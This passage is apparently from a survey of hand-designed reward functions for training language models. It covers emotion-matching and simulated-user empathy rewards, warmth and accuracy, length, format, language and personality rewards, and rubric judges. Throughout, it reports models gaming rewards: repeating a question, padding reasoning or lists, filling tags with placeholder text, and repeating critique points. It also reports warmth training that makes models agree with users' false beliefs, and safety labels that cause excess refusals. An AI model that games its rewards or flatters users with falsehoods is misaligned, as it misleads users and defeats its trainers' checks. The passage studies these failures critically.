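The model without reinforcement learning scored 14.27, higher than all ten single-reward models. The comparison is loose because the single-reward models were evaluated in a separate round, but it does not support the idea that a more positive chatbot is a better one. In the paper's sample chat, the sentiment model answers "hello!" by saying that it spends a lot of time in its sunroom and that this is a great feeling. The reply is positive, as the reward requires, but has little to do with the greeting.

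The lowest-scoring model gamed the question reward. With word-level training, it quickly learned to keep repeating one question, which earned the full reward every time. Utterance-level training on the same reward produced the best of the single-reward models, so the training method can affect whether a policy finds a loophole. People chatted longer with the bot that repeated its question than with any other bot in either round. Saleh and colleagues recorded chat length as a sign of engagement, but this result suggests that it is a poor one.

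They expected a combination of five partly conflicting rewards to be harder to exploit, and the total ratings for the combined reward are higher. Word-level training still left the model slightly worse than before, mainly because its replies became less varied, as the diversity rating fell from 4.43 to 3.67. Utterance-level training scored 0.22 points out of 28 higher than the untuned model, but the paper gives no margin of error. Utterance-level training has clearer benefits on narrower measures. Training against toxicity cut the share of replies with a swear word from 1.5 percent to less than 0.5 percent, a measure that does not depend on the toxicity classifier.

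### Matching the emotion of the message

A reward based on a sentiment classifier favors cheerful replies even when the conversation is sad. Srinivasan, Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Natural Language Generation Using Reinforcement Learning with External Rewards*, instead rewarded replies for matching the emotional tone of the message. They reasoned that the tone of a conversation does not usually change much from one turn to the next. They kept two of Li and colleagues' rewards, ease of answering and semantic coherence, and replaced information flow with the new term.

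The term relies on a published list of 13,915 English words that people had rated on three scales. Valence is how pleasant a word is, arousal is how calm or excited it makes the reader, and dominance is how much in control it makes the reader feel. Each word becomes a point with three coordinates. Words that are not on the list get the values 5, 1 and 5, which the researchers treat as neutral. Averaging the points for all the words in a text gives the emotion of the text, and the term measures how far apart the message and the reply are:

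$$r_{\text{emotion}} = \lambda \, p(a) \left\lVert \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{j=1}^{|X|} v(x_j) - \frac{1}{i} \sum_{k=1}^{i} v(y_k) \right\rVert$$

Here v(w) is the three scores of word w. The first average covers the |X| words of the message, and the second covers the first i words of the reply. The double bars denote the straight-line distance between the two averages, p(a) is the probability of the reply, and λ is a constant.

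Suppose a customer writes "Terrible service". The table uses invented word scores and leaves out λ and p(a).

| Text | Scores for each word (valence, arousal, dominance) | Average | Distance from the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message: "Terrible service" | (2, 6, 4) and (6, 4, 6) | (4, 5, 5) | |
| Reply: "Terrible service" | (2, 6, 4) and (6, 4, 6) | (4, 5, 5) | 0 |
| Reply: "Stupid customer" | (2, 5, 4) and (6, 4, 6) | (4, 4.5, 5) | 0.5 |
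| Reply: "Sincere apologies" | (7, 4, 6) and (5, 4, 4) | (6, 4, 5) | 2.24 |

If the term treats a small emotional distance between message and reply as a good fit, a copy of the message gets the best possible score. In reply to an angry complaint, an insult scores next best because it is about as angry, and an apology scores worst. Matching the other person's emotion works when two friends share good news, but an upset person usually needs a calm answer. Averaging over words also discards word order and most of the effect of negation. If "not" is missing from the word list, "not happy" counts as a slightly weaker form of "happy".

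There is also a problem with the sign. The text of the paper says that the system minimizes the mismatch between message and reply. The total reward for movie dialogues, however, is the sum

$$R = 0.25 \, r_{\text{ease}} + 0.35 \, r_{\text{coherence}} + 0.40 \, r_{\text{emotion}}$$

Reinforcement learning maximizes this total, and the emotion term has a positive weight, so the formula as printed rewards a large distance. The apology in the example above would get the higher reward, but so would a furious reply to someone who has just announced a wedding. The code may have subtracted the term instead. The positive sign may have come from an earlier version of the formula that was part of a loss, which training minimizes, and was not changed when the formula became a reward.

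For a second dataset, Yelp restaurant reviews, Srinivasan and colleagues added a reward that they call human feedback. Yelp readers can mark a review as useful. The researchers divided the reviews into useful and not useful by their scores, left out those with no score, and trained a support vector machine, a simple kind of classifier, to tell the two groups apart. During reinforcement learning, this classifier labeled each generated text as useful or not. All four rewards had a weight of 0.25. The reward reflects human feedback only indirectly, since the readers voted on other people's reviews and never read the model's text.

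The new model had higher BLEU scores than the same model without reinforcement learning on both datasets (0.38 against 0.15 for movie dialogues, 0.21 against 0.014 for Yelp), although the researchers consider such measures inadequate. They also asked crowdworkers to rate 100 replies per dataset from 0 to 2. Emotional appropriateness averaged 1.53 for movie dialogues and 1.66 for Yelp. But the crowdworkers rated only the model with reinforcement learning, so their ratings are not evidence that the rewards helped. The paper compares these ratings only with those of a different system from 2018, which scored 1.33 on emotional appropriateness and differed in more than its rewards. The paper also concludes that the usefulness reward raised the ratings. This conclusion seems to be based on the higher scores for Yelp, but the Yelp dataset also contained a different kind of text.

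One of the paper's own examples shows that a continuation can match the input's tone without staying on topic. The input is a happy review of a shooting range that mentions friendly staff and fair prices. The trained model continues by praising a limited menu and the freshness of the meal.

A more recent proposal penalizes emotional similarity instead. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) argues that chatbots mirror their users' feelings too much, and subtracts a penalty from the reward for helpfulness:

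$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} - 0.1 \cdot \max\big(0, \text{sim}(E(x), E(y)) - 0.3\big)$$

E turns a text into a vector that represents its sentiment, and sim is the cosine similarity of two such vectors. A similarity of 0.8 would reduce the reward by 0.05 points. Similarities below 0.3 carry no penalty, so the term gives the policy no incentive to answer joy with gloom. The paper offers the values 0.1 and 0.3 as a theoretical starting point, not as experimental results. The penalty would avoid the insult in the example above, but it would also discourage a warm reply to good news. Whether a reply should match the user's emotion depends on the situation, which a single distance with a fixed sign cannot take into account.

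### Scoring the user's reaction

If a designer cannot specify the right tone in advance, the reward can be based on how the reply affects the user. Natasha Jaques and colleagues tried this in 2019 on recorded chats between people and bots, and found that the sentiment of the person's messages was the best single reward they tested. Real conversations are slow and expensive to collect, so newer systems mostly use a language model to play the user.

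*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a project at the Chinese company Tencent, built such a system for emotional support. The simulated user has a personality, a backstory, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting sincere praise. After each reply, the language model that plays the user reasons about how the reply would make this person feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the next message. The conversation ends when the user's goal is met, the score falls to zero or ten turns have passed. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

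The training used 500 scenarios and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights. On 100 new scenarios, the average final emotion score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76 to 9 percent. These results are from the best of four versions, which was trained with PPO and had to write out its thoughts before each reply. PPO without the thinking step reached 61.7, while GRPO reached 72.0 with thinking and 68.3 without.

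The title is short for "reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards", but "verifiable" means less here than it does for a mathematics answer checker. A language model decides how an imaginary person would feel, and people can verify only the reasoning it writes down. By default, the same model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users in both training and testing, so the policy may have learned what raises this simulator's score, which could differ from what comforts people. Wang and colleagues point to a strong correlation between the emotion score and an established psychological questionnaire, but that correlation comes from conversations with models that had not been trained on the score.

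They also argue that their model did not game the reward, mainly because its replies did not simply grow longer as the scores rose. That rules out only one shortcut. In replies labeled by a language model, praise for the user became much more common during training, as did expressions of deep empathy, while advice stayed rare. Upset people may well want such replies, but a policy would also learn to write them if flattery reliably raised the score, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. The versions that did not think before replying tended to settle on phrases such as "I'm here for you", which suit almost any sad message.

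Making the simulated user stricter, a possible defense, made the results worse. The researchers built a simulated user that revealed less about its feelings and accepted fewer of the model's suggestions. The model trained with it scored 66.4 on the standard test, compared with 79.2 for the model trained with the ordinary simulator. The model trained with the ordinary simulator also scored higher when tested with the stricter user, by 59.6 to 44.7. Without the thinking step, training with the stricter user raised the standard score only from 13.3 to 19.8. The researchers suggest that a weak model gets too little useful feedback from such a demanding user.

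### What other judges find

*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) retested the RLVER model on three benchmarks, using three newer language models as judges for each. SentientBench uses the same kind of simulated user that supplied RLVER's reward. EQ-Bench 3 tests emotional intelligence through role-play and transcript analysis, and EMPA tests whether empathy suits a particular person. Each cell shows the original Qwen model's score, then the RLVER model's.

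| Judge | SentientBench | EQ-Bench 3 | EMPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 → 46.5 | 42.5 → 44.2 | 15.4 → 26.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 → 53.1 | 43.4 → 44.0 | 16.0 → 14.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.9 → 65.0 | 32.1 → 32.0 | 23.0 → 19.2 |

The gain on SentientBench persists with different judges, so the model did not merely learn the quirks of DeepSeek-V3. On EQ-Bench 3 the gain almost disappears, and on EMPA two of the three judges scored the trained model lower than the original. The model seems to have learned mostly how to please this type of simulated user. Some caution is warranted because Huang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they found the same pattern in Kardia-R1, another model with an empathy reward. All three judges scored Kardia-R1 higher than the original model on SentientBench and much lower on EQ-Bench 3.

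Their own method changes the reward from turn to turn. A separate model reads the conversation and writes criteria for the next reply, with weights for understanding the person's situation, acknowledging their feelings and helping them move forward. Early in a painful conversation, feelings might get most of the weight, and practical help might get more once the person asks what to do. Replacing the emotion score with this reward raised the EQ-Bench 3 result from 44.2 to 55.9 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge and from 32.0 to 37.7 with GPT-5.5. The size of the improvement on EMPA depends heavily on the judge. The new model scored 83.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38.4 with GPT-5.5.

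Policies can learn obvious tricks when the judge is weak. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a small language model with 3 billion weights scored the replies of a policy that was learning to talk like a person. The policy learned to write very long replies, needlessly reaffirm what the other speaker had said, ask unnecessary questions and repeat recent turns word for word. It even put several alternative replies in parentheses, presumably because this made it more likely that at least one would score well. Filters and a reward for length stopped some of these tricks, but new ones appeared. All of them worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that was too expensive to use in training.

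Another defense is to add a reward that the usual tricks would lower. *Echo-N1* (2025) combines a score for empathy with an equally weighted score for sounding human. A reply full of stock reassurance might do well on empathy but should lose points for sounding artificial. However, both scores come from language models trained as judges, so a policy could still learn to produce replies that score too high on both.

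### Warmth and accuracy

A reward for the user's feelings doesn't measure whether the reply is true. In emotional support, comfort and accuracy can conflict, because a false but comforting answer may please the user more than a correction. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) provides the best evidence of such a conflict. However, it used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, rather than reinforcement learning, so there was no reward to game.

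The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style. According to an earlier version of the paper from 2025, they told it to use empathy, reassurance and the tone of a close friend, and to keep every fact the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, from a small open one with 8 billion weights to GPT-4o itself. Human raters confirmed that the results sounded warmer.

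The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four tests of factual accuracy. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general trivia. The original error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent, and the average increase was 7.4 points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to about 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. In the paper's illustration, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

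Several checks suggest that warmth itself was responsible. The researchers rewrote the same conversations in a cold, direct style and trained three of the models on them. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before training, and were consistently lower than those of the warm models. Warm replies were also shorter, but error rates still rose by 7.0 points after adjustment for length. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold styles may still differ in ways other than warmth.

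A reward for warmth might not have the same effect, since the policy would learn from its own replies instead of from rewritten ones. The risk could be greater, because training would keep pushing the policy toward whatever pleases the user. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too sycophantic. Wang and colleagues checked whether the RLVER training had damaged other abilities and found that accuracy on mathematics problems fell only from 77.8 to 76.6 percent, while programming scores rose slightly. But the warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment also did about as well as before on a standard mathematics test, and most of them did on a test of general knowledge. Their errors appeared in open-ended answers, especially to people who were sad or mistaken, so a test of an empathy reward would need questions of that kind. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest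 rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but it is not yet known whether that would preserve both.

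## Rewards for length, format and style

Many of the rewards that developers use to train large models come from simple programs that count words, look for required tags or check which language a text is in. Developers usually add these rewards to one for correct answers, to deal with side effects such as rambling replies or reasoning that switches between English and Chinese. A score for a chosen personality is vaguer, and in 2026 OpenAI found that one had taught its models to talk about goblins.

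### Length bonuses and penalties

The simplest length bonus grows with the word count up to a limit. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) uses one in a reward made entirely of surface features. For a reply of n words, V of them different, the reward is

$$r = \min\left(\frac{n}{50}, 1\right) + \frac{V}{n} + 0.3\,p - 0.3\,s$$

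where p is 1 if the reply contains sentence-ending punctuation, s is 1 if it has fewer than five words, and both are otherwise 0. A 50-word explanation with 35 different words and a full stop scores 2.0. Fifty different words in random order, followed by a full stop, score 2.3, the highest possible total. The formula ignores the question and the medical content, so a dangerous answer can score as well as a correct one.

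More often, developers want shorter text. *MAGE* (2026), which trains language models to act in games and other tasks, charges a penalty that starts at half the maximum length L_max:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } L < \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\max} \\[4pt] \dfrac{L - \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\max}}{\tfrac{1}{2}L_{\max}} & \text{if } \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\max} \le L < L_{\max} \\[4pt] 1 & \text{if } L \ge L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

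With a limit of 1,000 tokens, a response of 750 tokens would lose 0.5 points. Success earns 10 points and failure loses 10, so a single penalty cannot make a short failure score higher than a long success. *Magistral* (2025), a paper on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, describes a similar penalty that reduces the reward gradually, and only when a reply nears the hard cutoff.

*Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) added a length penalty because one model often failed to produce the end-of-text token and kept writing until it reached the maximum length. The main reward was SARI, a standard score for simplified text. If the output was more than five words longer than the reference, the penalty multiplied this reward by a factor that shrank exponentially with the excess. Unlike a fixed deduction, such a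 factor can reduce even a very high score to almost zero.

### A length reward for reasoning

Reasoning models write out a series of working steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Longer chains often lead to better answers, but their length is hard to control. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) first trained two models with a reward of 1 for each correct answer to a mathematics problem. The chains grew until many ran past the length limit, and accuracy collapsed.

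The researchers then designed a reward that depends on both correctness and length:

$$R(L) = r_L + \frac{1}{2}(r_0 - r_L)\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

L is the reply's length in tokens, and L_max is the length limit, which was 14,336 tokens in the main experiments. The reward moves smoothly from r₀ for a very short reply to r_L for one close to the limit. For correct answers, it falls from 2 to 1, which favors brevity. For wrong answers, it rises from −10 to 0, which encourages the model to keep working on a problem it has not solved. Any reply that reaches the limit gets −10.

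| Share of the limit used | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.00 | −10.00 |
| One quarter | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| One half | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| Three quarters | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| All of it | −10.00 | −10.00 |

This reward made length and accuracy steadier and improved results on several benchmarks. When the researchers instead made the reward for correct answers rise with length, from 0 to 10, the chains grew explosively.

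The rewards in the table also leave a loophole, because a policy that cannot solve a problem can gain about seven points by using three quarters of the limit instead of one quarter, whatever the extra tokens contain. With enough training, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which the researchers took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches.

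### Repetition penalties

Yeo and colleagues responded by penalizing repeated sequences. If a run of 40 consecutive tokens has already occurred in the reply, each token in the repeated copy receives −0.05. At its steepest, the length reward adds about 0.001 points for one more token in a wrong answer, so the penalty for a repeated token is over 40 times the length reward it can add.

The penalty applies to the repeated tokens rather than the whole reply, so it targets repetition more precisely. The researchers also tested how far back the penalty should reach. PPO normally gives each token credit or blame for everything that follows it. When the penalty shrank by 0.1 percent for each token further back, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark was 58.0 percent, compared with 55.7 percent when it did not shrink. On another mathematics test, accuracy was slightly lower with the shrinking penalty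 (4.6 against 5.0 percent).

The model trained with the penalty wrote shorter chains of thought and scored higher on the benchmarks than the model trained without it. But the penalty detects only exact copies, so a model could still pad its reasoning by rewording the same step. The researchers also found that the penalty had to be stronger when accuracy was low, because the length reward then favored long replies more strongly.

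Repetition penalties are older than reasoning models. *Cold-Start Reinforcement Learning with Softmax Policy Gradient* (2017) describes a summarizer that sometimes got stuck on a word, as in "US R&B singer Marie Marie Marie Marie". The remedy was a term for each token z_t:

$$\text{DUP}_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } z_t = z_{t-1} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With this term, the summary continued "Marie Christina has" instead. The rule catches a word repeated immediately, but not a repeated phrase such as "the singer, the singer".

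A length reward does not always lead to repetition. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* measured the longest repeated passage in each solution. Repetition was high at the start of training, largely because the model kept repeating the command that draws a box around the final answer, but it dropped after about 15 steps and stayed low. A model trained on correct answers without the length reward had the same early problem, so the length reward probably did not cause it.

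### Required tags

An answer checker has to find the answer before it can check it. Developers therefore often require the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its final answer between another. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives accuracy and format equal weight:

$$R_{\text{rule}} = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

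A program can check tags reliably, but Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, found that a loose check can be satisfied in many ways. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In the final version of the reward, the model earned 1 point for the correct format and lost 1 for an incorrect one. It also earned 2 points for a fully correct answer, lost 1.5 for a wrong one, and lost 2 for a missing or unreadable one.

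Under the researchers' earlier, looser rules, the model skipped the reasoning or put it inside the answer tags. It guessed repeatedly and added irrelevant text. It also filled the reasoning section by copying the question or writing placeholder phrases such as "thinking process here". The researchers gradually tightened the rules to require that each tag appear exactly once and in the right order, that the program be able to read the answer, and that the reasoning be genuine. Pattern matching can enforce the first two requirements, but it cannot reliably tell reasoning from filler.

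Xie and colleagues call the resulting reward "nearly unhackable", based on their monitoring of the outputs. The puzzle results partly support this claim. Average accuracy rose from 19 to 89 percent. On puzzles with eight people, more than in any training puzzle, it rose from 1 to 67 percent. A model that had learned only to imitate the format could not have made these gains, because the answers also had to be correct.

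Once a model follows the format consistently, a format reward provides little further training signal, because every reply gets the same score. *AffectGPT-RL* tested a format reward of 1 or 0 on a model that had already learned the layout from examples, and found that the reward had little effect by itself.

### Staying in one language

When DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, only on rewards for accuracy and format, the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought. The rewards did not discourage this, since a correct answer earned the same whatever language the reasoning was in. For the next model, R1, the company added the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language:

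$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

If 180 of 200 words are English, the reward is 0.90. Replacing the 20 Chinese words with English ones would raise it to 1, but adding 200 more English words would also raise it to 0.95, so the formula slightly rewards lengthening reasoning that mixes languages.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a test in which DeepSeek trained a smaller model, with 7 billion weights, with and without this term. The model's reasoning mixed languages more and more as training went on, unless the term was included. Accuracy on mathematics was about the same either way, but accuracy on programming was slightly lower with the term. DeepSeek accepted this drop because people find the output easier to read. The test covers only one small model, so the effect on accuracy could be different for the full-size R1.

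*Magistral* uses an all-or-nothing reward for language consistency. A program removes formulas and code from the problem, the reasoning and the answer, and a classifier identifies the language of each. If all three match, the reply earns an extra 0.1. Unlike DeepSeek's formula, this reward does not rise gradually as the language becomes more consistent, and a few stray foreign words probably would not change the classifier's decision. Mistral also translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages so that the model had to practice reasoning in each of them.

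It is unclear whether mixing languages helps a model reason. In *Logic-RL*, replies that contained certain Chinese words generally scored lower than replies without them, and the paper concludes that mixing harms reasoning. But the model may have switched languages more often on the puzzles it found hardest, so the comparison does not show that mixing caused the errors. DeepSeek's experiment is better evidence because it changed only the reward. It suggests that forcing a model to use one language makes it perform slightly worse, at least in programming.

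### OpenAI's goblins

Unlike length or tags, nerdiness cannot be measured by simple counting. ChatGPT users could choose a Nerdy personality, with instructions to be playful, wise and enthusiastic about science. OpenAI used a reward to encourage this style during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explains how this reward gave several generations of models a habit of mentioning goblins, but does not give the reward's formula.

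The company first noticed the habit in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increase did not seem alarming, because one "little goblin" in an answer is harmless and the habit did not lower any test score.

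Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. If the models had simply learned a trend from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

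To find out what in the training favored these words, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. They then checked how each reward had scored the two groups. The Nerdy reward stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets.

Comparing outputs for the same task rules out topic as the reason that answers mentioning goblins score higher. It does not prove that the words themselves raised the score, since an answer that mentions goblins may also be more playful in other ways. This distinction matters little for training, because any mention of goblins in a high-scoring answer becomes more probable along with the rest of the answer.

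This explained the goblins in the Nerdy answers but not those in other settings, because OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. When staff tracked mentions of goblins during training, they found nearly the same proportional rise in samples without the instructions. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so a change that makes "goblin" more likely in one setting can also make it more likely in another.

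Reusing the models' own outputs probably spread the habit further. The reward favored playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. Some of these outputs then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which further increased the mentions, including in the next model. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

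OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 dropped. It also removed the reward that favored them and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction not to mention them when GPT-5.5 is used in Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction covers all animals and creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

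Retiring the personality therefore removed the main source of goblins in GPT-5.4, but the next model still picked up the habit. The instruction in Codex only suppresses the habit, which remains in the model's weights. OpenAI expects the changes to its rewards and data to make goblins less likely, but its account includes no results from a model trained entirely after those changes.

### Longer lists of emotions

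*AffectGPT-RL* trained a model to watch a video of a person and list the emotions it recognizes. The model learned to pad its answers with extra emotion words because a small gap in the reward formula favored longer lists. To score a list, a program first reduces each word to a basic form, so that "happier" becomes "happy". It then merges synonyms, such as "joyful" and "happy", and groups related emotions using a chart called an emotion wheel. After removing duplicates, it compares the groups in the model's list with those in the human label.

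The score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's groups that are in the label) and recall R (the share of the label's groups that the model found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The program averages this score over five wheels. A word from the wrong group lowers precision, but a synonym doesn't, because the program merges it with the word it repeats. Each extra emotion word also gives the model another chance to match the label. The padded lists took longer to generate and were harder to read.

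The paper tested three penalty factors for lists longer than the label. In the table, m is the number of words in the label and k is the number in the model's list. The test score is the same F1 measure, as a percentage.

| Factor when k is greater than m | Value for m = 3, k = 6 | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / (k − m + 1) | 0.25 | 67.60 |
| m / k | 0.50 | 67.79 |
| log m / log k | 0.61 | 68.05 |
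| No penalty | 1.00 | 68.39 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists, and the scores fell by less than one point. The model without reinforcement learning had scored 62.52, so most of the gain remained. The first penalty was too strict and interfered with the reward during training, so the paper recommends the other two. The third is otherwise the mildest, but as printed it becomes the harshest when the label has only one word, because log m is then zero and any longer list earns nothing.

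The patch therefore controlled the length of the lists, but did not completely stop the model from naming too many emotions. In tests where the model only had to say whether a person's feelings were positive or negative, it still tended to name subtler emotions. The paper gives this as one reason its score on one such test fell from 81.3 to 79.4.

### Critiques that multiply and repeat their points

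In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba encountered two kinds of padding, one after the other. They trained a model to compare two answers, write a critique of them and choose the better one. Rewarding only the right choice was not enough, because a model can guess correctly half the time. Even strong models often chose correctly for bad reasons. The researchers therefore also rewarded critiques that made the same points as a human critic.

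Their first version measured recall, the share of the human's points that also appeared in the model's critique. In a preliminary check on 49 examples, recall was the most accurate way to tell sound critiques from unsound ones, at 94 percent. But when they used recall as the reward, the model learned to make an excessive number of points, since each new one might match and wrong ones weren't penalized. The reward rose while performance on benchmarks fell.

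The researchers switched to F1, which penalizes points that the human did not make. The model earned a bonus if the choice was correct and F1 was above 0.5. During longer training runs, the model began to repeat identical points, and its critiques became extremely long. The reward for similarity rose while the reward for the right choice fell.

An example with invented numbers shows how repeating a point could earn the bonus. Suppose the human made two points and the model makes four, one of which matches a human point. Recall is 0.5, precision is 0.25 and F1 is 0.33, which is too low for the bonus. If the model states the matching point four times and the judge counts each copy, four of its seven points match. Precision rises to 0.57 and F1 to 0.53, so the model earns the bonus without adding any new insight.

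To fix this, Wang and colleagues instructed the language model that computed the similarity to check first whether the critique repeated the same argument. They report no test of this change by itself, but the results for the finished system are encouraging. Its average accuracy across seven benchmarks was 63.4 percent, compared with 61.6 percent for the same training without the similarity reward. Its critiques also used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 without the reward, which would be unlikely if it were still copying its own points. Because the comparison model never had the similarity reward, these results do not show how much of the repetition the new instruction prevented.

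## Written checklists scored by a language model

A word counter cannot measure whether a medical answer is safe or a story is coherent, so many developers now write a rubric, a list of criteria in plain language, and have a second language model, the judge, check each reply against it. Rubric rewards still count as hand-designed, even when a language model drafts the criteria.

### OpenAI's rules for refusals

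Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used this approach at OpenAI to teach a chatbot when and how to refuse a request. They broke a safety policy into short statements that are true or false of a reply, for example that it contains a brief apology or that it criticizes the user's morals. For each statement, the judge answers yes or no, and the system records the probability of "yes". The total reward adds these features, φ₁ to φ_N, to the score of a learned reward model trained only on helpfulness:

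$$R(x, y) = R_{\text{learned}}(x, y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, \phi_i(x, y)$$

To set the weights w_i, the researchers generated replies of known quality, such as a perfect refusal, a preachy refusal and a reply with forbidden content. They then fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked these replies correctly. The fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop.

Researchers on the team then evaluated three models without knowing which had written each reply. The last column is the F1 score calculated from the other two columns.

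| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules clearly did better than the human labels, which made the model refuse too often. The rules beat helpfulness training alone by only 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8.

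The method needs a capable judge. The largest model OpenAI tried classified 94 percent of the statements correctly, but the smallest classified only 44 percent correctly, which is worse than chance. Mu and colleagues expected that rules would be harder to write for subjective tasks, such as writing a high-quality essay.

### From a question to a reward

One set of rules can cover many refusals, but an answer about kidney disease needs different criteria from one about quantum mechanics. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore used a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. Language models wrote each rubric from the question and a reference answer. The rubrics had seven or eight criteria on average, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini to judge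 its replies against the rubrics.

The researchers tried two ways to turn the judgments into one number. In the explicit version, the judge marks each criterion c_j as 1 (met) or 0 (not met), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the reply meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

In the implicit version, the language model reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. This avoids setting weights by hand but hides how much each criterion counted.

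One question in the dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates that a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents but recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting too fast can cause complications. Suppose a reply does the calculation, recommends all 780 and gives no warning. The table applies the explicit version's weights to the printed rubric, with the criteria shortened.

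| Criterion | Weight | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why to correct only partially | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the safer dose | 0.7 | Only the first half |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes |
| Says that the base deficit calls for caution | 0.3 | No |
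| Pitfall: does not mention the risks of overcorrection | 0.9 | Yes, as worded |

The weights add up to 5.3. The reply earns 1.7 points for the formula and the patient's values alone, a reward of 0.32. A lenient judge might also credit the half-met criterion, which raises the reward to 0.45. Adding the pitfall raises it to 0.62. Gunjal and colleagues gave pitfalls a positive weight, assuming that each describes something good, such as avoiding misinformation. This one describes a fault, so its positive weight would reward the reply for leaving out the warning.

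Adding up points also loses information, because a reply with the right formula and the wrong dose gets the same total as one with the right dose and the wrong formula. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a method from exam statistics that treats the whole pattern of passes and failures as evidence about a single underlying quality. Across four benchmarks, this method scored 1.7 points higher on average than GRPO.

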